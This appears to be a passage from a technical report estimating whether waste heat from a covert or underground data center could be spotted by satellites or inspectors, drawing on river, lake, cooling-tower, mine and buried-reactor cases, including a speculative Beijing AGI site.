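where u is the speed of the water, W the width of the river and E a coefficient that describes sideways mixing. Suppose that the river of 120 cubic meters per second is 80 meters wide and 2 meters deep and flows at 0.75 meters per second. A typical E for such a river is about 0.07 square meters per second, which puts L at about 27 kilometers.

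Until then, the warm water hugs the bank. At a distance x downstream, the water along that bank is warmer than the rest of the river by about

ΔT = P / (ρ c h √(π E u x)),

where h is the depth. In the example, this is 2.9 °C at 100 meters and 0.9 °C at 1 kilometer, compared with the final average of 0.2 °C. The surface may be warmer still close to the outfall, because warm water floats until turbulence breaks up the layer.

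This doesn't help a satellite with large pixels. A Landsat 8 thermal pixel is wider than the whole river, so it averages the warm bank with the cool one and some dry land, and would show less than 0.2 °C of warming at any point downstream. At 1 kilometer downstream, the warm strip is still only about 16 meters wide at half its peak strength. HotSat-2 could distinguish it if somebody had requested an image of that stretch of river.

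Thermometers in the water can detect waste heat better than either satellite. Ordinary instruments can measure a difference of 0.2 °C between two points on a river, and the example river would take about 200 kilometers to lose two-thirds of its extra heat to the air. An inspector could estimate a suspect site's power by measuring the temperature upstream and downstream and using the dilution formula in reverse, though towns, tributaries and sunshine between the two points would also affect the result.

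### Low flow and ice

River flow often varies by a factor of ten over a year. If the example river fell to 12 cubic meters per second in a dry late summer, 100 MW would warm it by 2 °C, and the operator would have to pass a fifth of the river through the heat exchangers to keep the cooling water from warming by more than 10 °C. A 90-day run may overlap with a dry spell, so the driest weeks of the year are the best time to look for the warming.

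In winter, even a small temperature rise can be detectable. A river under ice is at almost exactly 0 °C, so any added heat melts the ice or keeps the water open. Open water at freezing point loses very roughly 300 watts per square meter when the air is at −15 °C. At that rate, 100 MW would keep about a third of a square kilometer free of ice, or about 4 kilometers of a river 80 meters wide. The open water would be about 15 °C warmer than snow-covered ice, which would be close to air temperature, and Landsat could easily detect the difference. Ordinary photographs would also show the gap in the ice, as would radar, which works through cloud.

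Some rivers have ice-free stretches every winter, at rapids, below dams and where towns release wastewater. An analyst would need images from earlier winters to show that an ice-free stretch is new.

In a lake in winter, a warm discharge can sink beneath the colder surface water once it cools to about 4 °C, the temperature at which fresh water is densest. The plume may then disappear from a thermal image some way from the outfall while much of its heat is still in the lake.

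### How large a cooling pond must be

A lake with little flow through it can lose heat only from its surface, through evaporation, radiation and warming the air. Without added heat, the surface settles at an equilibrium temperature, Te, at which it gains and loses heat equally. For each degree above Te, each square meter of surface loses heat at a net rate K. Zhang and von Hippel give K as generally 20 to 40 watts per square meter per degree, depending mainly on wind and temperature.

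Water leaves the plant at a temperature Td, cools as it crosses the pond and re-enters the plant at Ti. It cools fastest at first, when it is hottest. A strip of surface of area dA loses K(T − Te)dA watts, and the water passing beneath it cools by a small amount dT. Adding up these strips from outlet to intake gives the area the pond needs for each unit of heat:

A / P = ln r / (K (Td − Ti)), where r = (Td − Te) / (Ti − Te).

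For the cooling pond at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, they assumed a K of 30 and temperatures of 35 °C at the outlet, 25 °C at the intake and 20 °C in the undisturbed pond. These values give an r of 3 and an area of 3.7 square kilometers per gigawatt, which is within the range of 2 to 8 given in engineering handbooks.

The handbook rule gives a pond of 0.2 to 0.8 square kilometers for the reference case, 0.02 to 0.08 for a 10 MW site, and 0.6 to 2.4 for a 300 MW site. Many countries have thousands of lakes that size. But the surface of the reference-case pond would be 4 to 17 °C warmer than normal on average, across 20 to 80 Landsat 8 pixels. A pond is most efficient when the hot water spreads over the top without mixing into the cooler water beneath, because a hotter surface sheds more heat, but this also makes the pond easier to detect.

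The same heat warms a larger lake less. Once the lake's temperature has settled, its average warming is P / (K A). The table uses a K of 30.

| Lake surface | 10 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 km² | 0.8 °C | 8 °C | 25 °C |
| 1 km² | 0.3 °C | 3.3 °C | 10 °C |
| 5 km² | 0.07 °C | 0.7 °C | 2 °C |
| 20 km² | 0.02 °C | 0.2 °C | 0.5 °C |

A lake 5 meters deep gets most of the way to these values in about eight days, and one 10 meters deep in about sixteen, so a 90-day run would be more than long enough to reach them. The water near the outfall would be warmer than the average, as in a river.

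### Plumes that satellites and aircraft have recorded

Nuclear reactors have supplied most of the evidence. Zhang and von Hippel collected several images.

| Site | Heat source | Image | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | Four reactors, up to about 8 GW of waste heat | Landsat 5, April 22 and May 8, 1986 | Surface temperatures of the pond before and after the accident |
| Lake Kyzyltash, Russia | Reactors at Ozersk | Landsat 5, August 1, 1987 | Plume up to 10 °C warmer than the lake |
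| Lake Kyzyltash, Russia | Reactors at Ozersk | Landsat 5, May 13, 1993 | Larger plume, up to 15 °C warmer |
| Savannah River, United States | Two reactors of more than 2.5 GW each | Aircraft at 1.2 km | Hot streams about 4 km long |
| Trombay, India | Two reactors, of 40 and 100 MW | IKONOS, visible light, February 27, 2000 | Pale discharge water mixing into a darker bay |

The Chernobyl images come from two consecutive Landsat passes, 16 days apart. Landsat took the first four days before the accident, when the reactors were running normally, and the second after the whole station had shut down. Few sites allow such a direct comparison of the same pond with and without its heat load. Spring weather would also have changed the pond's temperature in those 16 days, so the disappearance of the warm pattern near the outfall is better evidence of the shutdown than any absolute temperature.

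The pond's size provides a rough check on the formula. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that the pond needed to cover about 20 square kilometers, although their ratio of 3.7 square kilometers per gigawatt gives 30 for 8 gigawatts. Both figures fall within the handbook range, so the formula is accurate to within perhaps a factor of two.

At Lake Kyzyltash, the plume ran north along the eastern shore. The site's five plutonium reactors had reportedly all closed by the end of 1990, but the plume was larger and hotter in 1993 than in 1987. Zhang and von Hippel presume that the heat came from reactors making tritium, another weapons material. The warm water therefore did not prove that the site was still producing plutonium.

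The two Savannah River streams covered more than 0.5 square kilometers with water at least 5 °C warmer than the river. If the area shrank in proportion to the heat, 100 MW would leave about a hectare that warm, the size of one Landsat 8 pixel. This estimate is crude, because the water ran through creeks and swamps that slowed its mixing, but it suggests that the reference case would warm a much smaller area.

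Trombay is the only case near 100 MW, and its larger reactor, Dhruva, has exactly the power of the reference case. But the image does not measure temperature. Discharge water often looks different because it carries more silt or less algae, and the image would look much the same if the pumps were running with the reactors off.

### A hundred-kilometer plume off Korea

The Younggwang nuclear power station, on the west coast of South Korea, has six reactors that together generate 5,900 MW of electricity. Ahn, Shanmugam and colleagues (2006), in *Application of satellite infrared data for mapping of thermal plume contamination*, traced its warm water in Landsat and NOAA weather satellite images from 1985 to 2003. They found the plume 70 to 100 kilometers south of the outfall during the summer monsoon and 50 to 70 kilometers to the northwest in winter. It was about 2 °C warmer than its surroundings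 in summer and 2 to 4 °C warmer in winter. *Detection of Thermal Plume Signature in and around the Younggwang coastal waters*, also by Ahn, Shanmugam and colleagues, reports no plume before the station began operating in 1986.

Some of that warmth probably came from the sun. The coast has wide tidal flats, and on the rising tide the water over them was 5.4 to 8.5 °C warmer than the water offshore. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the falling tide may have carried this sun-warmed water out to sea.

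A heat balance supports their caution. A station of this size should reject about 12 gigawatts of heat. Sea that is 2 °C warmer than normal loses about 60 extra watts per square meter, so 12 gigawatts can keep at most 200 square kilometers that warm. A plume 100 kilometers long could therefore average at most 2 kilometers wide. By the same balance, the reference case could keep at most 1.7 square kilometers 2 °C warmer than normal, and only if the warm water stayed in a thin layer at the surface.

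On three dates, Landsat's temperatures for the plume were 1.8, 3.0 and 2.2 °C higher than those from the weather satellites. These differences are as large as the temperature difference between the plume and its surroundings, so an analyst who compared a warm reading from one satellite with a cool reading from the other could find a plume that did not exist.

Researchers therefore work hard to establish how warm the sea would have been without the plant. *Study on the distribution characteristics of warm drainage*, on a nuclear plant in Fujian, China, used long-term thermal images from before the first reactor started. Anyone checking a suspected data center could do the same, since Landsat's archive goes back decades.

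It is hard to tell how far the heat spreads, even when the source is known. At Rosignano, in Italy, the chemical company Solvay discharges hot water through a canal into the sea. *Can hot water discharged from industrial processes enhance the likelihood of waterspouts?* (2026) had hourly temperatures of the discharge, but the volume of sea it warmed remained highly uncertain. It assumed a volume of about 50 million cubic meters and allowed for exchange with the surrounding sea. In the reference case, the discharge would warm that volume by 0.04 °C a day without that exchange, but even a slow current would carry most of the heat away.

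Power stations usually return their water 8 to 12 °C warmer than they took it in, though some nuclear plants warm it by more than 15 °C, according to SEOS's *Thermal Pollution*, an educational resource. A data center with the hottest server coolant could discharge water 40 °C warmer than the sea, so it would need only 0.6 cubic meters of seawater per second to carry away 100 MW of heat.

### Heat from computers on the seabed

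Undersea data centers put the heat into the water without an outfall. In a cluster of the kind that Teague and colleagues examine, 75 to 100 steel pods of 2 MW each would sit about 35 meters down, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. The whole cluster would release 150 to 200 MW. Their calculation is the dilution formula with the flow of a river replaced by a current u passing through a slab of water of width w and depth h:

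ΔT = P / (ρ c u w h).

They ask how fast the current must be to keep the surface from warming by more than 0.3 °C. They take 200 MW, a cluster 100 meters wide and a mixing depth of 10 meters, which stands for summer conditions, when a warm upper layer sits on colder water. With 4.0 MJ/m³·K for seawater, the answer is

200 × 10⁶ ÷ (4.0 × 10⁶ × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 m per second.

Coastal currents usually run well above that, so they conclude that thermal detection is unlikely in most open coastal water.

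For calm water, the paper assumes 150 MW of heat, a cluster 300 meters wide, and a wind-driven current of 0.005 meters per second. The heat warms the water by 0.68 °C if it mixes through the full 35-meter depth, and by about 2.4 °C if it mixes through only 10 meters. The paper therefore rules out coves, sheltered inlets and lakes as hiding places.

They describe these as order-of-magnitude estimates. The result depends heavily on the mixing depth. The critical current would fall to 0.05 meters per second if the heat spread through all 35 meters, and rise to 0.56 meters per second if it gathered in a layer 3 meters thick.

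Heat released at 35 meters might not reach the top layer, because a warm plume draws in cooler water as it rises. By the standard formula for a plume in still water, the heat from a single 2 MW pod would mix with five or six cubic meters of water per second over a 35-meter rise and arrive only about 0.1 °C warmer than its surroundings. If the top of the water column were 5 °C warmer than the bottom, as it might be in summer, the plume would lose its buoyancy after rising about 15 meters and spread out there. The summer figure of 2.4 °C therefore applies to a shallow site, or to one where something else stirs the heat upward. For pods at 35 meters it is probably too high, at least in the first weeks of a run.

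The other weak point is the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C that Teague and colleagues used as a yardstick, which they took from ocean basins with relatively steady temperatures. Coastal water can vary far more, as it does over the tidal flats at Younggwang, and this would make detection harder than they suggest. But an analyst looking at one image needs to know how much neighboring patches of water differ at the same moment, not how much a basin varies over time. On a calm night that difference may be less than 0.3 °C, and combining many clear images might reveal an even smaller rise.

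Currents near the coast also change with the tide. If the tidal current peaks at 0.5 meters per second, it stays below 0.17 for about 80 minutes each time it turns, which is roughly a fifth of the time. Some satellite passes would happen during those intervals, though an analyst would need a tide table to know which.

The main conclusion still holds despite these objections, because most of them lower the chance of finding warmth above a seabed cluster. It does not apply to a buried data center that pumps its warm water into the sea through a pipe near the shore. Teague and colleagues make a similar distinction, explaining that Younggwang's plume was so visible because the water enters the sea at a single point on the surface. If 100 MW from a shore outfall spread into a layer 2 meters thick and 100 meters wide, the current would have to exceed 0.4 meters per second to keep the temperature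 rise under 0.3 °C.

### A lake beside a military complex in Beijing

A lake might partly hide a data center's heat, according to one published conjecture. According to Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center*, China is building a military command center about 20 miles southwest of Beijing that satellite images suggest will cover 1,500 acres (6 square kilometers), ten times the size of the Pentagon. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also contain a large data center for training artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He argues that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and also mask their thermal signature "to a degree." He wrote the post as a personal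 opinion for his newsletter, the China-Russia Report.

Webster acknowledges that this is speculation. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, in a review he calls preliminary and non-specialist. The claim about the lake can still be tested, because it depends on the lake's area and the amount of heat.

Qinglong Lake is a former reservoir. Visit Beijing's *Qinglong Lake Park* (2021) gives the area of the lakeside park, not of the water, as 1,000 mu, or 0.67 square kilometers. The table uses three possible lake sizes and again a K of 30.

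| Assumed lake surface | Warming at 100 MW | Warming at 450 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km² | 7 °C | 30 °C |
| 1 km² | 3.3 °C | 15 °C |
| 3 km² | 1.1 °C | 5 °C |

The second column is closer to Webster's scenario of hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would release 450 MW. At that load, the lake would have to cover 15 square kilometers to stay within 1 °C of its natural temperature, two and a half times the area of the military complex.

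The calm-water estimate by Teague and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Scaled to 100 MW, it gives a rise of 0.5 to 1.6 °C for water that passes the heat source once. In an enclosed lake, the water returns already warm, so the temperature rises until the surface loses heat as fast as the computers add it.

The lake would spread the heat over a wide area, and the site could do without cooling towers and their vapor. A uniformly warm lake has no sharp edge for an analyst to notice, except at the shoreline. But an analyst could compare it with other reservoirs in the same Landsat image, and in January, when lakes around Beijing freeze, 100 MW would probably keep most of a 1-square-kilometer lake free of ice.

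Anyone on a boat could supplement satellite readings by lowering a thermometer into the lake. Visit Beijing's *Summer in Beijing* advertises a beach, jet skis, kayaks and dragon boats there.

The same balance can give an upper limit on the waste heat entering the lake. If the lake covers 1 square kilometer and its surface stays within 1 °C of similar reservoirs nearby for several weeks, it is absorbing at most about 20 to 40 MW more than they are. That would rule out the campus Webster describes, unless most of its heat went somewhere else, but it would not rule out a 10 MW site.

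## Hot and moist air from shafts and cooling towers

A site with no river, lake or coast nearby can release its heat into the air, as most surface data centers do. But a cubic meter of air absorbs only about 1.21 kilojoules for each degree it warms, roughly 1/3,500 as much as the same volume of water, so the operator must move a very large volume of air or evaporate water into it.

### Heating air or evaporating water

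If the air leaves a site 15 °C warmer than it entered, the reference case needs a flow of

100 × 10⁶ W ÷ (1,210 J/m³·K × 15 K) ≈ 5,500 m³ per second.

That airflow would replace all the air in a cavern of 500,000 cubic meters every 90 seconds. At 10 meters a second, a brisk speed for a shaft, it would need 550 square meters of opening, or 28 shafts, each 5 meters across. The incoming air would need about the same area again. Fans would need about 8 MW to push the air against a resistance of one kilopascal, which is modest by mining standards.

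If hotter coolant let the air leave 35 °C warmer, 2,400 cubic meters a second would be enough.

Evaporation carries far more heat per kilogram moved. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 megajoules, so absorbing 100 MW takes 41 kilograms of water a second, or 3,500 cubic meters a day. That is roughly what 24,000 people use at home, at 150 liters each a day. A pipe 20 centimeters wide could deliver it. Once-through cooling would need about sixty times the flow.

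| Heat rate | Airflow at a 15 °C rise | Opening at 10 m per second | Water evaporated instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 550 m³ per second | 55 m² | 350 m³ a day |
| **100 MW** | **5,500 m³ per second** | **550 m²** | **3,500 m³ a day** |
| 300 MW | 16,500 m³ per second | 1,650 m² | 10,600 m³ a day |

In a wet cooling tower, hot water drips through packing while air flows up past it, so the tower removes heat both by warming the air and by evaporating water. According to Zhang and von Hippel, warming a kilogram of air from 20 to 30 °C absorbs 10 kilojoules, and evaporating the 12 grams of water needed to keep it saturated absorbs another 28. At that rate, the tower would need only about 2,200 cubic meters of air a second for the reference case and would evaporate about 32 kilograms of water a second. Operators also drain off some water to keep salt from building up, so the supply would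 still be close to 41 kilograms a second.

### What each method leaves outside

A facility that vents warm, dry air still needs large openings and big, noisy fans, but the air itself is nearly invisible to a thermal satellite. *Deeply Buried Facilities* (Sepp, 2000), a paper for the US Air War College, claims that satellites can see the distinctive signature of hot air leaving a vent. Zhang and von Hippel explain why this is only partly true. Gas molecules radiate mainly at wavelengths that cooler air higher up reabsorbs, while water droplets also radiate at wavelengths that reach space. A satellite can therefore detect a plume of droplets, but at a dry vent it detects only the grilles, walls and ground that the air has warmed.

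Those surfaces are small. If grilles as warm as the exhaust covered all 550 square meters of opening within one Landsat 8 pixel, they would raise the pixel's reading by about 0.8 °C, twice the sensor's design limit. A single 5-meter shaft would raise it by about 0.03 °C. HotSat-2 could show such a shaft as one or two warm pixels.

Snow makes a dry vent easier to find. If one percent of the heat in the reference case reached the surrounding snow, it could melt a fresh 10-centimeter layer from about 2.5 hectares in a day. The bare ground would be visible in ordinary photographs and would reappear after every snowfall.

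Moist exhaust leaves more evidence than dry exhaust. The site needs a water supply line, a drain for the salty leftover water and usually a tower. In freezing weather, droplets drifting from the outlet coat nearby trees and fences with frost. White vapor is hard to see against snow in visible light, but Zhang and von Hippel note that it looks bright at wavelengths of about 1.6 and 2.2 micrometers, where snow looks dark. Landsat satellites record both bands.

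### When a vapor plume becomes visible

Warm air can hold much more water vapor than cool air, and the limit rises faster at higher temperatures. When saturated exhaust mixes with cooler outdoor air, its temperature and water content fall in proportion. Because the limit follows a curve, the mixture can contain more vapor than air at its temperature can hold. The excess condenses into droplets, which make the plume visible.

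Further mixing eventually brings the water content back below the limit, and the droplets evaporate. Zhang and von Hippel call this the critical dilution point. The number of times the exhaust must be diluted to reach it is

R_d = (T_o − T_i) / (T_c − T_i),

where T_o is the temperature of the exhaust, T_i that of the outdoor air and T_c that of the mixture at the critical point. Their chart shows exhaust at 25 °C entering outdoor air at 8 °C and 70% humidity. The mixture reaches the critical point at about 14.7 °C, so the plume vanishes once the exhaust has spread through about 2.5 times its original volume.

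Cold weather makes a visible plume much longer. Saturated air at 20 °C, released into air at −10 °C and 80% humidity, stays visible until it is diluted about twentyfold. In a hot desert, the exhaust from a wet tower can be cooler than the air outside, so mixing immediately warms and dries it, and the visible plume ends at the tower's mouth.

Exhaust that has only been heated never forms a white plume. It contains the same amount of water as the outdoor air and is warmer, so no mixture of the two can reach saturation. A white plume above a shaft therefore means that the air picked up moisture underground, from cooling equipment or from wet rock.

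The distance a plume travels before it is dilute enough depends on how turbulent the air is. For a tower 60 meters high with an opening 30 meters wide, in air at 20 °C, Zhang and von Hippel calculated these lengths:

| Weather | Plume at 80% humidity | Plume at 50% humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny afternoon with strong mixing | 50 m | 20 m |
| Average mixing | 200 m | 80 m |
| Clear, still night or early morning | 500 m | 200 m |

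In cold or humid air with little wind, a plume can extend for several kilometers. Each square meter of the tower's opening releases about 0.3 MW, so the reference case would need an opening about 20 meters across. In the model, plume length scales with the width of the opening, so the plume would be about two-thirds as long as the table shows.

### Towers seen from above

Zhang and von Hippel tested their reasoning on images of reactors and uranium plants. The clearest shows Seversk, a Siberian city then known as Tomsk-7, where the Soviet Union made plutonium. An American Corona spy satellite took it on September 15, 1971, with a resolution of about 1.8 meters. It shows fourteen towers, which probably served two reactors of 1,200 and 1,900 MWth. Each tower could probably shed 200 to 250 MW, at least twice the heat of the reference case. White clouds fill the operating towers, and thinner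 plumes rise above them. Some of the vapor hardly extends beyond the rim, but a 30-meter opening is easy to see at that resolution.

A shutdown would be harder to confirm by satellite at Israel's Dimona reactor. Zhang and von Hippel put its power at about 70 MWth, and a Corona image shows that its cooling tower has fans and two vents. They warn that the dry desert air could leave little or no plume. A plume would be easiest to see on a cold, damp morning. At 5 °C and 90% humidity, saturated exhaust at 20 °C would have to be diluted more than fivefold before its plume disappeared.

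Pakistan's Khushab reactor has a similar tower and probably similar power. A one-meter-resolution image taken by the commercial satellite IKONOS in February 2000 shows barely visible vapor over some of the vents. Zhang and von Hippel took this as confirmation that the reactor was operating.

The absence of a plume is stronger evidence that a plant is not running when another plume nearby shows that the weather would have allowed one. The IKONOS satellite photographed the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, China, on February 5, 2000. The image shows no vapor over the plant's sixteen cooling cells, but it does show plumes from a coal-fired plant. This is good evidence that the enrichment plant, which at full capacity released nearly as much heat as the reference case, was not running.

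The vapor from the Portsmouth plant, which released about ten times the heat of the reference case, appears in the Landsat 5 thermal image from the windy day when the roofs were blurred. But when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared Landsat 5 thermal images of a 60 MWth reactor with cooling towers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, one taken with the reactor on and the other with it off, it found no convincing difference. That reactor released more than half the heat of the reference case, so a blank Landsat image is only weak evidence that there is no site of that size.

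### What analysts look for at vents

The National Security Archive's *Underground Facilities* (2012) collects documents dating back to the early Cold War on the US government's study of buried military sites, mostly bunkers and weapons plants. Sepp notes that such sites normally stay connected to outside power, water, sewage, ventilation and communications. Connections such as power and water would be much larger for a 100 MW data center than for a command post.

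Vents can also show where to inspect. Sepp calculates that if the entrance tunnel is 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometers) long, the hall could be anywhere within about 4,600 acres (19 square kilometers). A group of large shafts suggests a much smaller area, though the hall may not be directly below them because ducts can run sideways.

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied the problem for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In their report, Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, examined the shimmer of hot air. Warm air bends light slightly less than cool air, so the scenery behind a vent seems to tremble. The bending angle is roughly

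θ ≈ (n − 1)(ΔT / T)(ΔZ / ΔX),

where n is the refractive index of air, ΔT the warming, T the absolute temperature, ΔZ the thickness of the warm air along the line of sight and ΔX the width of its edge. They imagined an observer 3 kilometers from a vent, with a lens 6 centimeters wide and a hillside 10 kilometers away as the background. They used 0.001 for n − 1, which is about three times too high, and a warming of 30 °C. With the correct value of 0.0003 and the 15 °C assumed here, the shimmer would still be about ten times the smallest movement the lens could resolve.

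From above, the background is the ground beside the vent, only a few meters behind the warm air. That ground appears to move by less than a millimeter, so Happer and colleagues consider shimmer very difficult to detect from aircraft or satellites. It could be easier to see through binoculars from a neighboring hill than from a satellite.

Fans also vibrate. Happer and colleagues list ventilation ducts, generator exhausts, transformers and exposed water pipes as targets for a laser that measures vibration from a distance. A contractor had already used one on an exhaust stack serving underground generators. Ground sensors can also detect machinery, but they must be within about 200 to 600 meters of it in solid rock, and closer in soil, to record its highest frequencies. According to the report, the sound of one exhaust fan reveals little by itself, but locating the fan can show where the ducts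 run. DARPA reported in 2004 that signals from underground facilities can indicate what a site does and how active it is. The agency was preparing to demonstrate a prototype network of ground sensors.

Happer and colleagues repeat the field's common saying that there are "no silver bullets." Their main example is Korea, where hundreds of people searched for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarized zone and found four in 16 years. Most of the useful information came from defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. Those tunnels contained no large machines giving off heat, so a buried data center should be easier to find. But it would be one site among many, since there may be more than 10,000 underground facilities worldwide, according to a National Security Archive text reposted by beSpacific.

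The public reports are old. According to Inside Defense, the Pentagon in February 2024 ordered a new study of how well the United States can locate and attack deeply buried sites. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's advisory panel, had completed a study of such targets but published no details.

### Mines and tunnels that vent for ordinary reasons

Most large air shafts belong to mines, railways and roads. The figures below are rough estimates based on typical engineering values, and individual sites vary widely.

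A modern mine's airflow depends largely on its diesel engines. Several mining regulators require about 0.05 or 0.06 cubic meters of fresh air a second for each kilowatt of engine power underground. A fleet with 15 MW of engines therefore needs 750 to 900 cubic meters a second. If the engines run at a third of their rated power on average and turn a third of their fuel energy into work, they give off about 15 MW of heat. Hoists, pumps and warm rock add more heat. The deepest South African gold mines, more than 3 kilometers down, need tens of megawatts of refrigeration.

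A busy railway tunnel 50 kilometers long might contain four heavy trains at once, each drawing about 4 MW. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and the trains push much of the warm air out through the tunnel mouths. A 2-kilometer road tunnel that carries 4,000 vehicles an hour receives about 7 MW of heat from burning fuel.

| Site | Airflow | Heat released | How the heat varies |
|---|---|---|---|
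| Large mine with diesel equipment | 500–2,000 m³ per second | 15–50 MW | With season and production |
| 50 km railway tunnel | A few hundred m³ per second | about 16 MW | With the timetable |
| 2 km road tunnel | A few hundred m³ per second | about 7 MW at rush hour | Falls sharply at night |
| Buried data center, 10 MW | 550 m³ per second | 10 MW | Nearly constant |
| Buried data center, 100 MW | 5,500 m³ per second | 100 MW | Nearly constant |

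A 10 MW data center cooled with dry air that warms by 15 °C could pass for any of these. At 30 MW, its airflow would match that of a large mine, and beyond about 50 MW only a few of the world's biggest mines would be comparable, so the resemblance ends somewhere between 30 and 50 MW. Hotter exhaust would require less airflow, but it would look less like a mine's, because miners have to breathe the air underground and can't work long at 45 °C.

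Seasonal changes in heat output can also help distinguish a mine from a data center. The rock keeps a mine's exhaust at about the same temperature all year. If 1,000 cubic meters of moisture-saturated air leave the mine each second at 20 °C, it releases more than 50 MW when the outdoor air is at freezing point and almost nothing on a warm, humid summer day. A data center's heat output would barely change between seasons.

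Evidence other than heat may settle the question sooner. A mine that needs 1,500 cubic meters of air a second also brings up thousands of tonnes of ore and waste rock a day, which trucks, trains or conveyors must move. That much airflow at a mine that ships no ore or closed years ago would justify a visit.

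## Nuclear reactors built inside mountains

Underground nuclear reactors are the closest precedents for getting large amounts of heat out of a mountain. From the 1950s on, several countries installed reactors in rock caverns, some to protect them from bombs and others to contain an accident. Reactors can't run without a heat sink, so their histories show what a buried heat source needs.

### Seven buried reactors

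The table lists the reactors by size. Zhang and von Hippel give the power and most of the dates for the three Russian reactors. The other figures are rounded.

| Reactor | Thermal power | Years of operation | Where the heat went | Trace outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD, Zheleznogorsk, Russia | 2,000 MW | 1958–1992 | Yenisei River, directly | Warm, radioactive water |
| ADE-1, Zheleznogorsk | 2,000 MW | 1961–1992 | Yenisei River, directly | Warm, radioactive water |
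| ADE-2, Zheleznogorsk | 2,000 MW | 1964–2010 | Yenisei River through a secondary loop; town heating | Warm water, heating pipes |
| Chooz A, France | about 1,000 MW | 1967–1991 | Meuse River | Warm water, outdoor turbine hall |
| Ågesta, Sweden | 65 MW | 1964–1974 | Heating for a suburb of Stockholm | Heating pipes |
| Lucens, Switzerland | 30 MW | 1968–1969 | Probably the Broye, a small river | Slightly warmer water |
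| Halden, Norway | 25 MW | 1959–2018 | Steam for a paper mill | Steam line, vapor from the mill |

The rock around the Halden research reactor could absorb only a small fraction of its heat. The reactor hall was about 30 meters long, 10 meters wide and 26 meters high, under 30 to 60 meters of rock. Granite can absorb 25 watts per square meter over 90 days, so the hall's walls, floor and roof would take about 70 kilowatts, or 0.3% of the reactor's output. The operators sent steam to the paper mill next door, which needed it anyway, and the heat then left in the mill's vapor and wastewater. Nobody was trying to hide the reactor, but its heat would have been hard to distinguish from the mill's.

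Lucens was an experimental power station that turned about 6 MW of its reactor's 30 MW of heat into electricity. Moisture in its gas cooling circuit corroded the metal around the fuel, and the corrosion products blocked a cooling channel. When the operators restarted the reactor on January 21, 1969, fuel overheated and melted, and a pressure tube burst. The cavern held back most of the radioactivity. Until then, waste heat had been a modest problem. If the remaining 24 MW had gone into the Broye at a flow of 8 cubic meters per second, the river would have warmed by about 0.7 °C.

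Chooz A stood near the Belgian border and gave off about 700 MW of waste heat, seven times the reference case. At a flow of 150 cubic meters per second, typical for the Meuse there, this would warm the whole river by 1.1 °C. At 30 cubic meters per second, which is possible in a dry summer, the rise would be more than 5 °C. The reactor was in a cavern, but the turbine hall was outside, so the station was easy to see. Ågesta sent most of its heat to homes in Farsta, a suburb of Stockholm. This worked best in winter, and running at full power in July would have required another heat sink.

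### Three large reactors beside the Yenisei

The Soviet Union built a much larger underground complex in Siberia to make plutonium for weapons. It is on the right bank of the Yenisei, downstream from the city of Krasnoyarsk, and its closed town, Krasnoyarsk-26, was later renamed Zheleznogorsk. American intelligence called the site Dodonovo, after a nearby village. Construction began in 1950, and more than 27,000 prisoners were working there in 1953. *Releases of Radionuclides to Surface Waters at Krasnoyarsk-26 and Tomsk-7* (Waters, Compton and colleagues, 1999) puts the reactors and the plutonium extraction plant in tunnels 250 to 300 meters below the surface. Heat would take more than a thousand years to reach the surface by conduction through that much rock.

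The first two reactors, AD and ADE-1, drew water from the river, passed it through their cores and returned it. The third, ADE-2, kept its core water in a closed loop and transferred the heat to river water in a second loop. It also supplied electricity and heating to the town, so it kept running after the other two closed in 1992. By then its operators had reduced its power by about 20%.

Together the three reactors produced up to 6,000 MW of heat, sixty times the reference case. They are the largest known heat source anyone has put underground, and almost all of their heat had to go into one river.

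### Whether the river could hide 6 gigawatts

Zhang and von Hippel wrote that, with perfect mixing, the Yenisei might have hidden the heat of all three reactors from the ASTER satellite sensor, whose detection limit was 0.2 °C. They said the river carries "at least some thousands" of cubic meters per second past Krasnoyarsk. At their dilution ratio of 1,200 cubic meters per second per gigawatt, hiding 6 GW would take a flow of 7,200 cubic meters per second.

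Waters and colleagues give the river's average monthly flow just upstream of Krasnoyarsk before and after 1967, when a hydroelectric dam began to regulate it. The table shows how much 6 GW of heat would warm the river at those flows if the heat mixed completely into the water.

| Month | Average flow, 1902–1966 | Warming | Average flow, 1967–1986 | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 597 m³ per second | 2.4 °C | 2,356 m³ per second | 0.6 °C |
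| March | 491 m³ per second | 2.9 °C | 2,486 m³ per second | 0.6 °C |
| June | 8,930 m³ per second | 0.16 °C | 3,239 m³ per second | 0.4 °C |
| August | 4,060 m³ per second | 0.35 °C | 3,442 m³ per second | 0.4 °C |
| November | 967 m³ per second | 1.5 °C | 2,057 m³ per second | 0.7 °C |
| **Whole year** | **2,920 m³ per second** | **0.5 °C** | **2,754 m³ per second** | **0.5 °C** |

Before the dam, only June had an average flow above 7,200 cubic meters per second, because of melting snow. After the dam, the highest monthly flow between 1967 and 1986 was 5,480, at which the reactors would still have warmed the river by about 0.26 °C. With perfect mixing, the river could have hidden about 2.3 GW from ASTER in an average year, a little more than the heat from one of the three reactors.

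ASTER could have observed only one of the three reactors, ADE-2, because the other two were no longer running when it went into orbit in December 1999. At 80% of its original power, ADE-2 would have warmed the fully mixed river by about 0.14 °C. The remark therefore holds for ADE-2, as long as the mixing was perfect.

### Radioactivity as a test of mixing

Perfect mixing is unlikely in a river this wide. Waters and colleagues give the Yenisei at Krasnoyarsk an average width of 1,000 meters, a depth of 2 meters and a speed of 1.7 meters per second. For a straight channel of that shape, the mixing formula gives a full-mixing distance of several thousand kilometers, longer than the rest of the river. Bends and islands speed up mixing, perhaps tenfold, but the heat would still need several hundred kilometers to mix fully.

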